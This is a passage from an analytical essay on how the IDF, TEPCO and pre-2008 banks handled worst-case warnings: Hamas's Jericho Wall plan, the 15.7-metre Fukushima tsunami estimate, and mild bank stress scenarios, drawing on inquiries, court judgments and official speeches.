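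Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that Major General Shlomi Binder, who held Finkelman's old post by the time of the attack, did not know about the plan either. The operations staff told investigators that they have no intelligence unit of their own and depend on what the agencies and regional commands send them.

None of these accounts shows anyone deciding to keep the plan from Halevi or Binder. More likely, officers who thought it unrealistic saw no reason to raise it with a superior.

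### The worst case on paper

A military command uses a reference scenario to decide what its troops must be able to handle. Southern Command had one for an attack from Gaza without any intelligence warning. Accounts of its most extreme version vary, but in all of them the attack is far smaller than the one that JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* describes from the army's own findings.

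| | Crossing points | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case according to Ynetnews | 6 to 8 | Several dozen |
| Worst case according to Zitun | 2 | About 70 |
| The attack, from the findings in JNS | 114 breaches | About 5,500 |

Zitun's figures match Parash Pleshet, a contingency scenario on which the army had briefed Binder, so the two worst cases may come from different documents. The bottom row also overstates the planners' error somewhat, because the total, which Zitun puts at about 5,000, includes Gazans from outside Hamas who crossed after its fighters had opened the fence. But even without foreseeing 114 breaches, the army had reason to revise its worst case, because it had a Hamas document describing a far broader assault. It left the worst case unchanged.

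One reason was that officers expected warning of any larger attack. According to Zitun, the army's assessments assumed that Israel would get some warning before Hamas started a war. But that warning had to come from military intelligence, where most people believed Hamas did not want a war. This belief therefore kept the estimate of the threat low and also made a warning less likely if the estimate was wrong.

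In November 2022 Southern Command summarised a conference in a document of roughly 60 pages titled "Portrait of a Campaign". One page covered the possibility of a large assault above ground, described as a "raid" rather than an "invasion". The General Staff was more worried about Hamas's rockets. It counted about 15,000, thousands of which could reach Tel Aviv, and most intelligence work on Gaza went into finding them. This priority was defensible because Hamas had fired rockets at Israeli cities in every recent war and had never overrun a division.

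Israel could have kept more troops at the fence without giving up that priority. A few extra companies would have had to come from other posts, and the country's leaders were more concerned about Iran, the West Bank and Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon. But reinforcing the border would have taken far fewer resources than a pre-emptive war, just as raising the port's substation costs less than rebuilding its wall. The army had instead reduced its deployment there because it trusted the new barrier.

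### "Completely imaginary"

According to testimony before the review committee, only two or three relatively junior noncommissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out its attack plan, Jericho Wall. One was an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Most accounts call her "V.", though some use "W.". In July 2023 she warned that a Hamas exercise had closely followed the plan.

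She wrote again in late September or early October, telling the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior intelligence officers that Hamas had trained forces for the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, reproduces part of the email.

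The division's intelligence officer had earlier told her that this was a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she returned at the end of September with signs of unusual activity, he said a raid was unlikely and postponed discussion until after Sukkot, a week-long autumn festival. Hamas attacked on Simchat Torah, the holiday that ends Sukkot. The army has since released the officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, from service, and in October 2026 the High Court allowed the press to name him.

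Hanauer and Connell call the treatment of people like V "suppression". If that means knowingly keeping a scenario out of planning, the term doesn't fit this exchange very well. Amidror heard the warning and rejected it, and no published evidence suggests that he privately thought she was right. Postponing the talk by a week also suggests that he saw no danger. This was a serious case of discounting, because the intelligence officer of the division in Hamas's path had a specific, documented warning that he could have checked.

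The wider culture may have made such warnings easier to dismiss. Hanauer and Connell write that military intelligence was too hierarchical and that officials stifled dissent, especially from women. The soldiers who monitored the fence cameras, mostly young women, had also reported signs of preparation. If officers gave those reports less weight because of who sent them, they applied uneven standards of proof. V. spoke up repeatedly and her seniors disagreed with her, which counts against silence as the main explanation, at least at her level.

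### The devil's advocate's four warnings

The Devil's Advocate Unit did roughly what its founders had intended. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that the unit's head gave four warnings in September 2023. He sent written notes on the 21st and 26th, spoke at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and repeated his warning the next day at a weekly debate attended by the head of military intelligence. He said the notes went to all decision-makers in the armed forces and the government.

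The evidence for this is a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack had proved him right, so hindsight may have made his account of the warning more precise. But dated notes that so many people had received would be hard to invent, and the letter describes a more modest prediction than the headline might suggest. He had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The letter, as reported, doesn't mention Jericho Wall or give a date for the confrontation.

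A commander who fully accepted this argument could still have prepared for the wrong attack, because "confrontation" might mean rocket fire, which the army was already watching for. V. knew how Hamas planned to attack, but others could object that it had no reason to do so. The devil's advocate had explained why Hamas might attack without describing how. Together, the two warnings would have answered the strongest objection to each. Neither the letter nor the published part of V.'s email refers to the other person's work.

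Commanders also had to judge how much they could infer from the dissent itself. A unit that must argue against the prevailing view will do so whether or not that view is correct, so its disagreement alone was weak evidence. Commanders could learn more from its reasons, which they could check, and perhaps from its making the same argument four times in a week, if that was unusual for the unit. The Times of Israel reports no reply from the recipients of the notes. An organisation that requires dissent but not a reply to it can easily come to treat the dissent as routine.

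### Red teams that agreed

The army also set up red teams in the weeks before the attack. They studied a series of mass protests along the border fence, which investigators later concluded had given Hamas cover for planting explosives. They also re-examined the belief that Hamas feared another war and wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel. At the end of September, they reported that they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar was behaving pragmatically and did not want to escalate. Their further conclusions were due in November.

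In the same fortnight, commanders heard from a devil's advocate who said a confrontation was close and from red teams who doubted it. How much weight the red teams' agreement deserved depends on whether they could have found the error, though they may have seemed more credible than the devil's advocate because nobody had ordered them to reach a particular answer.

Suppose commanders think there is a 10 per cent chance that Hamas is preparing an attack. When Hamas does want calm, a red team with its own sources would say so 90 per cent of the time. When Hamas is preparing an attack, the team would still report that it wants calm 30 per cent of the time. A report of calm from this team should lower the commanders' estimate to about 4 per cent. If the red team instead relies on the same intercepted conversations as everyone else, and Hamas has been staging them, the team will report calm 90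 per cent of the time in either case, so the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Commanders who wrongly believe that such a team has its own sources will lower their estimate to about 4 per cent without good reason.

The army's inquiries found that Hamas had used deception for years to appear restrained. Ynetnews does not say who sat on the red teams or what intelligence they saw, so it's hard to tell how close they were to the second case. The teams may also have weighed the evidence honestly and found that, on balance, it favoured the prevailing view. Hamas had stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza. In either case, the teams had little time to collect new evidence in the weeks before the attack.

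### The army investigates itself

On 27 February 2025 the army released summaries of its first investigations. In the English version, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the army said it had wrongly assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". According to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025), Israel had therefore tried to manage the conflict, believing it could contain Hamas or gradually weaken it without a major operation. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission had made some of the same findings about the 1973 war, including missed warning signs and an underestimated enemy.

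Parts of the army's account are hard to reconcile with the other evidence. One investigation found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". DW quotes a military official who told reporters, "We did not even imagine such a scenario." But military intelligence had the scenario in writing, and V. had said that Hamas was rehearsing it. The investigation's finding may mean only that nobody predicted an attack that morning. Zitun reports that the army also counted at least ten warning signs in the two years before the attack, and that it found no negligence by intelligence officers.

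Halevi's successor, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, asked a committee led by retired Major General Sami Turgeman to judge the quality of this work. The committee reviewed 25 investigations and interviewed about 80 officials. In November 2025 it named six main causes of the failure, including a lack of engagement with Jericho Wall, according to Israel National News. It also found that the army had not adequately investigated how it had handled the plan. All Israel News, citing earlier press reports, says the committee called this gap a "black hole".

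Later that month Zamir appointed Roni Numa, another retired major general, to fill the gap by leading a panel of former senior officers. Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack* that the panel had two months to trace how information about the plan moved through the army and could not recommend dismissals. It also had no authority to examine politicians. Zamir himself might be a subject of the inquiry, as The Jerusalem Post noted, because he had led Southern Command when Israel uncovered the plan (presumably the 2018 version).

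In July 2026, months past the deadline, Numa still described the investigation as under way. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026) reports that he said the army had failed for almost a decade to understand plans left "at our doorstep". The panel does not appear to have published final findings since.

Israel has no equivalent of the Agranat Commission for 2023. Netanyahu's coalition has said that an inquiry should wait until the war is over, and that a state commission would be biased because the head of the Supreme Court would choose its members. In a letter excerpted by Israel National News, Zamir asked for an external inquiry, like the one after the Yom Kippur War, to examine dealings between the army and the government. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports critics' fears that evidence will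 disappear and testimony become confused. The longer the delay, the more hindsight bias can affect what witnesses remember.

### Biased analysis, broken channels or too few spies

The Turgeman committee mainly blamed faulty analysis. According to its summary, quoted in Lappin's *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’*, the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". Hanauer and Connell also think that Israel could have prevented or greatly limited the attack by using the information it already had. The unofficial inquiry in JNS's *Civilian probe holds current former Israeli officials responsible for Oct 7 failures* attributes the army's lack of preparation to "arrogance".

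This reading looks stronger in hindsight, because at the time the staged conversations and months of quiet also looked like evidence. Still, the analysts made an error that is clear without hindsight. According to Zitun, they focused on Hamas's intentions and gave less attention to its growing capabilities. Hamas could fake its intentions much more easily than it could hide exercises and new equipment.

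Other evidence suggests that intelligence was poorly shared. Halevi and Binder never heard of the plan, and some of those who saw the 2022 version never learned about its predecessor. Hanauer and Connell found that intelligence staff shared reports informally, which limited how many people saw them. With better sharing, the plan might have reached a senior officer who had not already made up his mind. But Finkelman had the plan and took it seriously enough to give an order in July 2022, and the order had no result. Neither bad analysis nor a missing report explains that failure, and Zitun gives no reason for it.

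A shortage of good informants best fits the events of the last night. An inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, found that the country had few spies in Gaza after Hamas exposed a botched operation there in 2018 (Michigan Public (2025)). At about nine in the evening on 6 October, intelligence staff began to notice Hamas operatives entering tunnels and dozens of Israeli SIM cards coming into use inside Gaza. These could have been signs of an exercise. Binder heard about them at 2.30 am and, because the reports did not sound urgent, scheduled a General Staff assessment for 8.30, but the attack began at 6.29. A trusted informant inside Hamas might have told Israel in time whether Hamas was preparing an exercise or an attack.

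That argument is much weaker for the previous 17 months, when the army had the detailed plan and chose not to reinforce the border. The guiding assumption also contributed to the shortage of sources. Officials who believed that Hamas wanted calm moved intelligence resources elsewhere, and three months before the attack Netanyahu told the army to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. The assumption also helps explain why nobody thought Halevi needed to hear about the plan. It therefore accounts for more of the record than the other two explanations, although it can't explain why Finkelman's order was not carried out.

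Some former officers think all these explanations place too little blame on commanders. Hanan Shai, a retired colonel who served on the inquiry into Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, told Lappin that explaining the situation is the commander's job, not the intelligence staff's. Shai blames a military doctrine that relied on deterring enemies instead of defeating them. That doctrine would have made it particularly awkward to admit that deterrence had failed in Gaza.

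Numa's panel could narrow the disagreement by finding out who had read both the 2018 and 2022 versions of the plan. If many senior officers had read both and still called the plan unrealistic, better channels would probably have changed little. If almost nobody had, the army may have lost its best evidence of Hamas's intentions through poor record-keeping. The problem V. faced may persist. In *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*, Gordon and Rubinstein (2026) describe a report by the October Council, which campaigns for a state commission. Soldiers, lookouts and security officials told the council that personnel are still afraid to raise warnings.

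## The 2008 tsunami estimate at Fukushima

An organisation that receives an unwelcome estimate can reject it, as an Israeli intelligence officer did with V.'s warning, or ask experts to check it. Checking can leave a plan unchanged for just as long as rejection, though it looks more responsible. In the summer of 2008 Muto Sakae, deputy head of the nuclear division at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), learned of a calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi power station. TEPCO had prepared the plant for about 6 metres. In July Muto decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the method behind the new figure. The society's committee was still gathering evidence on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami across the site and three reactors melted down.

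### From 5.7 metres to 15.7

A 2025 Tokyo High Court judgment gives the most detailed account of what TEPCO knew. It draws on slides, minutes and testimony, and Courts of Japan publishes it in full. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above the local sea-level datum, and the seawater pumps for emergency cooling stood at 4 metres.

In February 2002 the civil engineers' society published a standard method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. The method placed no earthquake source off Fukushima in the Japan Trench, a deep trough in the seabed. TEPCO used it to calculate a height of about 5.7 metres. The company then raised a pump motor at reactor 6 that the water might have reached, according to a court text on the website of Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT, 2026).

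Five months later the government's earthquake research headquarters published a long-term assessment with a different view of the trench. The headquarters judged that a magnitude 8 earthquake of a type that causes unusually large tsunamis could strike anywhere along the trench, from the north-east coast to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo. It counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. At that rate the expected number in 30 years is 3 × 30 ÷ 400, or 0.225. If the earthquakes come at random, the chance of at least one in that period is 1 − e^(−0.225), or 20 per cent. The headquarters put the chance at 6 per cent for any particular stretch of about 200 kilometres.

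None of the three earthquakes had struck off Fukushima, and officials in the Cabinet Office doubted that anyone would spend heavily on defences against an earthquake with no precedent there. But a 6 per cent chance in 30 years means roughly one earthquake every 500 years. At that rate, a stretch of trench has about a 45 per cent chance of going 400 years without one, so the lack of earlier earthquakes there was weak evidence that the area was safe.

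The assessment had weaknesses. It treated the whole trench as one zone mainly because the plates meet in a similar way along its length. The Cabinet Office would have preferred not to publish it, and got a preface added warning of errors in the figures. In 2003 the headquarters rated its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. The seismologists had also disagreed about where the 1611 earthquake happened. Leaving that earthquake out would have lowered the 30-year chance for the whole trench only from 20 to 14 per cent, so the more serious doubt was whether the waters off Fukushima belonged in the zone.

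### Two requests for further study

TEPCO first put off the calculation in August 2002. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the regulator, asked the company to calculate a tsunami based on the new assessment. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes. After consulting one of the seismologists, the engineer proposed to deal with the assessment in a research project on tsunami probabilities, and NISA did not object.

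For that research, the civil engineers' society polled six seismologists in 2004. On average they gave 60 per cent weight to the view that such an earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench, and 40 per cent to the view that it could strike only where one had struck before. A TEPCO subsidiary weighted the two views equally and put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. A second analysis, which TEPCO commissioned in 2009, raised this to slightly under 1 in 10,000, but TEPCO received it only after the accident.

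In 2006 NISA told operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, and TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that they could no longer leave the assessment out of their calculations. TEPCO's subsidiary took a model of the 1896 earthquake and moved it to the position off Fukushima that would do the plant most harm. In March 2008 it calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site.

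The engineers presented the result to Muto on 10 June. They told him that the assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but that the conclusion could not be ruled out scientifically and the experts reviewing the plant would insist on it. The figure astonished everyone in the room. Muto asked about permits for a breakwater and ways to protect equipment, but in July he decided to have the society study the question first. Until the society finished, TEPCO would use its existing method in the safety review.

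Further study is a sensible response to a surprising result if the answer could change what the organisation does and if somebody has dealt with the risk of waiting. TEPCO's engineers addressed both conditions in a paper for other power companies, written after Muto's decision. They expected the study to take about three years, and thought that even then TEPCO would find it hard to reject the assessment completely, so it should make whatever improvements it could in the meantime. The decision to seek a better estimate is easier to defend than the failure to add protection while waiting for it. When the tsunami came, the plant had no defences designed for water above the 10-metre level.

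Muto's plan had outside support. In late 2008 TEPCO explained it to several specialists, and none of them said the reactors should stop. One thought the assessment's tsunami was too large to use in a safety review, and another did not expect such an earthquake off Fukushima. A third warned that TEPCO needed positive evidence before it could ignore the assessment, and advised it to look for sediment left by ancient tsunamis.

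TEPCO's choice of reviewer is more questionable, because it asked the society whose method had produced its lower estimate to judge the higher one. The committee that wrote the method had 29 members, 17 of them from power companies, their affiliates and the contractors that did the supporting research. However, the High Court found no sign of biased discussion, and the American nuclear regulator had ranked the method among the world's most advanced.

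In February 2009 the chairman, Katsumata Tsunehisa, and the president, Shimizu Masataka, attended a meeting where a department head said that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody asked who these people were or why they thought so. The official taking the minutes marked the tsunami entry on the handout with notes that translate as "there is a problem" and "can't put out". The High Court took the notes to mean that the figure was still too unsettled to publish.

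### What TEPCO said it had feared

That note can be read less innocently in light of TEPCO's own explanation. A reform document that a company task force presented in October 2012 listed among the underlying causes a fear that disclosing tsunami studies "would lead to immediate plant shutdown" (TEPCO, 2012).

The document also describes a fear that new measures for severe accidents, such as venting a reactor's containment or sharing power between reactors, would make people near the plants think the existing ones were unsafe. TEPCO had stopped adding such measures in 2002, and worried that more of them would encourage lawsuits and the anti-nuclear movement. It did not give this as its reason for having no higher tsunami defences, although the two fears are closely related and both involved a possible shutdown.

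Other entries describe people who sincerely underestimated the threat. The highest tsunami TEPCO's assessors knew of at the site was 3.1 metres, from an earthquake in Chile in 1960, so they thought 5.7 metres already included a generous margin. They did not realise that water above site level would lead directly to a severe accident. The risk management committee discussed tsunamis only as a licensing problem. TEPCO also concluded that it had underestimated how often tsunamis occur because it polled experts to fill gaps in the data.

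The company wrote these reflections after the disaster, when it needed to regain public trust, and labelled them provisional. They don't identify who had which fear. Muto may have been more worried about the science than about a shutdown, and the record of the June meeting is consistent with either.

A commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, spread the blame more widely in 2012. Its summary, excerpted in beSpacific's *Report*, calls the accident "clearly 'manmade'" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission also found "regulatory capture", meaning NISA had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. NISA's retreat after a 40-minute argument in 2002 fits that description, although it was also dealing with a new assessment that the seismologists had disagreed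 about.

### What TEPCO could have built

Slides shown to Muto in June 2008 included a proposal for a wall about 10 metres high on ground 10 metres above sea level. An offshore breakwater would have reduced the wall to about 3 metres, but it needed permits. The High Court saw no realistic prospect that TEPCO could have finished such works by March 2011, even if Muto had ordered them at once. The wall might also have been in the wrong place, only at the northern and southern ends of the site, because the calculation put the water directly in front of reactors 1 to 4 at only 9.3 metres. The actual tsunami flooded the whole area around the main buildings.

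TEPCO's power equipment was on the ground floor and in basements, behind doors and air vents that could not keep water out. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* reports that judges in 2022 thought TEPCO could have waterproofed the main buildings and equipment in about two years, which would have been in time. The High Court countered that engineers in 2008 relied on keeping the sea off the site and would not have trusted sealed doors alone against 5 metres of water. Shareholders also proposed putting an emergency power source on higher ground, according to the Taipei Times. In a 2012 document, TEPCO conceded that it could have acted if it had followed defence in depth, which requires planners to assume that each layer of protection will fail and to add another behind it.

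Closing the plant until the work was done would have been very expensive. The estimate also showed flooding at the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, and together the two plants met about 23 per cent of demand in TEPCO's area. According to the High Court, fuel for thermal power stations cost between 6.9 and 11.2 yen per kilowatt-hour, against 0.4 to 0.6 yen for nuclear fuel. Replacing the plants' output of roughly 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year would therefore have added between ¥420 billion and ¥720 billion to annual fuel costs. Even if a Fukushima earthquake every 500 years always caused the ¥13.3 trillion of losses that a court later counted, the expected loss would be about ¥27 billion a year. A long shutdown was hard to justify on money alone, though sealing doors and vents might well have been worth the cost.

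### Onagawa and Tokai No. 2

At the February 2009 meeting, Takekuro Ichiro, who headed the nuclear division, asked about two other plants on the same coast. An engineer answered that Onagawa stood on high ground and that the operator of Tokai No. 2 was considering alterations, so the problem concerned TEPCO and Tokai.

The Onagawa plant survived the 2011 tsunami without a meltdown. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen the site long before 2002, so the site's height shows the value of an early margin of safety but is little evidence of how a company treats an unwelcome estimate for a plant it has already built. In 2008, Tohoku Electric agreed with TEPCO's plan to wait.

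Tokai No. 2 is a closer comparison. In August 2008 the executive committee of its owner, Japan Atomic Power, approved work on defences based on the long-term assessment. When TEPCO explained its own plan to postpone the matter, people inside Japan Atomic Power questioned whether this was right, but the company eventually went along and left the assessment out of its formal safety review. From December 2008 to September 2009, however, it fitted flood doors, shutters and barriers to buildings, and it used spoil from other construction work to build an earth bank whose top was more than 10 metres above the local port's datum.

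The bank would have stopped a tsunami like that of 1677. But when Japan Atomic Power applied the model of the 1896 earthquake, it calculated a tsunami reaching 12.24 metres above the same datum. This was too high for the bank to keep out, so the company also worked on the buildings. Nobody set exact design conditions for the doors and shutters, and the High Court considered them inadequate as waterproofing.

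Japan Atomic Power had a smaller gap to close and a supply of free soil, and the 2011 tsunami was much lower at Tokai than at Fukushima, so its success can't show that similar works would have saved TEPCO's reactors. The High Court added that the company had not acted because it believed a severe accident would otherwise follow, which makes Tokai weak evidence that the assessment was convincing. Still, Japan Atomic Power built partial defences in about ten months while leaving the scenario out of its official review, which is good evidence that an operator could act on the assessment without being convinced by it.

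### How the courts disagreed

TEPCO shareholders sued the former executives on the company's behalf. On 13 July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto to pay TEPCO ¥13.321 trillion (Courts of Japan, 2022). The total consisted of ¥1.615 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water, ¥7.083 trillion for compensation and ¥4.623 trillion for decontamination and waste storage. The award was worth about $90 billion, far more than the four could pay.

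According to The Asahi Shimbun, the district court found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because the country's leading researchers had compiled it. The judges called Muto's delay extremely irrational and held that Katsumata and Shimizu should have questioned it after the February 2009 meeting. They rejected the claim against a fifth executive, Komori Akio, because work he could have ordered from July 2010 would probably not have finished in time.

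On 6 June 2025 the High Court cancelled the order. It agreed that power companies should respect the assessment, and that water even slightly above the 10-metre level could have led to a meltdown. But the judges reasoned that if the executives could have foreseen such a tsunami, they would have had to stop the reactors, because it might arrive before protective works were finished. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared most about electricity supplies and prices. The judges thought it fell short, citing the C grades, the disagreement among specialists and the lack of any objection from NISA. They found that Muto's request for more study was not unreasonable.

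The engineers who pressed for defences testified that they had felt no sense of urgency, and the High Court concluded that they had mainly wanted to pass the safety review. This makes them unlike Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who warned that a failed joint could kill people, and makes it harder to argue that Muto overruled staff who expected a disaster.

The ruling's weak point is that it requires as much evidence for any safety measure as for a shutdown, the most drastic one. An estimate can be too doubtful to justify closing a power station and still be good reason to seal its doors against flooding. The High Court thought that running the reactors during the work would have meant accepting the danger, but TEPCO accepted the same danger by running them with no work under way. The judges also counted NISA's silence in the executives' favour, though they did not decide whether NISA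 had behaved properly. If the Diet's commission was right about regulatory capture, TEPCO was partly responsible for that silence.

The criminal case depended on similar doubts. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a review panel forced a trial of Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto for professional negligence over harm that included the deaths of 44 patients during a hospital evacuation. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group critical of nuclear power, reports in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* that the Tokyo District Court doubted in 2019 whether the assessment was "considered objectively reliable". The court acquitted all three, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in 2023. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals concerning Muto and Takekuro, which made their acquittals final, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima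 operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). Katsumata had died in October 2024.

In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), the legal scholar Maeda Masahide describes the Supreme Court's decision as expected, given its earlier rulings on negligence. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than an award of damages, so the acquittals and the 2022 order could both have stood. The two judgments in the shareholders' case conflict more directly, because both courts applied the civil standard to the same decisions.

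CNIC says that Muto put off measures the company's executive committee had already approved, but the High Court found that the executives had only heard a brief introduction to the subject in February 2008, when the expected tsunami height was 7.7 metres or more. A manager had told prosecutors that the executives had approved the plan, but the judges gave this little weight because the manager was then a suspect and may have wanted to shift the blame.

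In *原発をめぐる裁判の現状と函館市* (2022), the shareholders' lawyer Kaido Yuichi lists seven rulings by other courts, from 2017 to 2021, that found TEPCO at fault on the same evidence as the criminal trial. In cases against the state, judges have sometimes avoided deciding whether the assessment was reliable. According to the Ministry of Justice's summary, a 2024 ruling held that the government was not liable whether or not the assessment made the tsunami foreseeable, because the plaintiffs could not show that stricter regulation would have prevented the accident.

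After the 2025 reversal, the shareholders' lead lawyer, Kawai Hiroyuki, said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, Nuclear Engineering International reported. MEXT's list of cases, *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026), includes eight judgments in evacuees' suits that the Supreme Court made final in January 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled in the shareholders' case by early December 2026. Even if the reversal stands, it offers little protection to an executive who receives a similar estimate today. The High Court wrote that directors of nuclear companies should now face a heavier duty, triggered by less specific evidence, because earthquake science is unlikely to become precise enough to predict when a tsunami will come.

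## Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis

Before 2008, large banks wrote the scenarios for their own stress tests, and they tended to write mild ones. This gave them even more control than TEPCO, which chose who would check its tsunami estimate. A banker openly told regulators why nobody ran harsher tests. After the crisis, governments began writing the scenarios themselves, and in the United States they did so for up to 33 large institutions a year.

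Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave the best-known diagnosis in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), a speech delivered five months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. He blamed disaster myopia, network effects and misaligned incentives.

### Calm years and hidden connections

Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate rare events, especially ones that last happened long ago. It was built into many banks' risk models because they needed huge amounts of detailed data, most of which came from the unusually calm decade before 2007. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations (a measure of how far results usually stray from their average) several days in a row. Haldane calculated that if daily losses followed a normal distribution, or bell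 curve, a loss of 7.26 standard deviations would occur about once in the age of the universe, so the simpler explanation for Goldman's figures was that the model was wrong.

British growth figures from the speech show how a calm period produces such errors. From 1998 to 2007 the economy grew by an average of 2.9 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The long-run average, from 1857, was 2.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Suppose a bank would lose £2 billion in any year when the economy shrank, and it assumes growth follows a bell curve. On the calm decade's figures, zero growth is 4.8 standard deviations below the average, so the chance of a shrinking economy is about 1 in 1.5 million a year and the expected loss is roughly £1,300 a year. On the long-run figures, zero growth is only 0.74 standard deviations below the average, so the chance is 23 per cent and the expected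 loss is about £460 million a year.

Even with the long-run figures, a bell curve makes deep recessions look too rare. It implies that output falls by 3.8 per cent or more about once in 63 years, whereas Haldane's historical figures suggest about once in 25. The choice of period also mattered a great deal, because Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year stress. The worst annual growth in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4 per cent, so a bank that looked no further back would have tested a recession little more than a third as deep as the long record suggested. Haldane admitted that officials were just as prone to this myopia as bankers. A bank could still reasonably have objected that two world wars made the long record a poor guide to 2007.

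It is harder to blame anyone for overlooking network effects. A bank's losses depend on whether its borrowers and trading partners can pay, which depends on their own partners. Assets whose prices normally move separately also tend to fall together in a crisis. Haldane recalculated a common measure of potential losses for several British banks, assuming other banks were also in trouble, and the typical bank's figure rose by about 40 per cent. No bank could have mapped all these connections alone, and Haldane doubted that the authorities could either. But banks could have allowed for several things going wrong at once, and a 2005 survey found that only a small minority did.

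### Why nobody ran a severe test

A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA held a series of stress-testing seminars for banks. At the first, officials learned that the stresses firms routinely used were very modest, and asked why. One banker replied that staff had "absolutely no incentive" to run severe tests and show management the results. In a shock that severe, the staff would very likely lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. The other bankers stared at their shoes. Haldane had expected the explanation to be myopia or the difficulty of modelling networks.

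The story is one official's recollection of one unnamed banker, and the other bankers' embarrassment doesn't show that they agreed. Haldane also told it after the crisis had made it look prophetic. It is more credible, though, because it embarrassed his own side too. The officials were aghast because they believed the state would not rescue banks that had mismanaged their risks. The banker had in effect given them an adverse scenario about their own behaviour, which they appear to have discounted, and governments later rescued one bank after another.

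In the banker's explanation, the employees were closer to the port manager who cancels a second survey, because they knew roughly what a severe test would show and had no reason to find out the details. This differs from the yes-man theory, since they didn't need to know what their bosses thought, and they had no alarming result to hide because nobody had produced one. A risk manager who ran a severe test anyway would also have had to argue with traders who were making large profits, and Haldane thought power had shifted to the traders during the boom.

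The Bank and the FSA later asked firms to run a common scenario resembling the crisis already under way. Some replied that it would take months, because they did such exercises only once a year, for the regulator. Haldane concluded that banks were using stress tests to manage regulation instead of risk, which he called "regulatory camouflage".

Haldane proposed that the authorities design severe scenarios and that every bank run them regularly. Supervisors would then work out how the banks' reactions affected one another, executives would have to explain their response, and banks would publish the results. He argued that officials should be less prone to disaster myopia than firms, which is hard to reconcile with his admission that they had suffered from it too. The United States had already tried an official scenario, and it had failed badly.

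### The official test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee American home loans. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of these loans. A 1992 law created a regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set part of the companies' capital requirement with a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten bad years, plus 30 per cent for management and operational risks. The test came into force in 2002. That year the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors wrote in a series called Fannie Mae Papers that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" for a company that met the standard.

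Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's main product, the 30-year fixed-rate mortgage, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). The law specified the interest-rate shocks and required their regulator, OFHEO, to base credit losses on the worst regional episode on record. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. House prices in the test followed those of the West South Central region from 1984 to 1993, rising by 2 per cent over the first ten quarters and then falling to 11 per cent below their peak. In the actual crash, national prices fell by almost 18 per cent.

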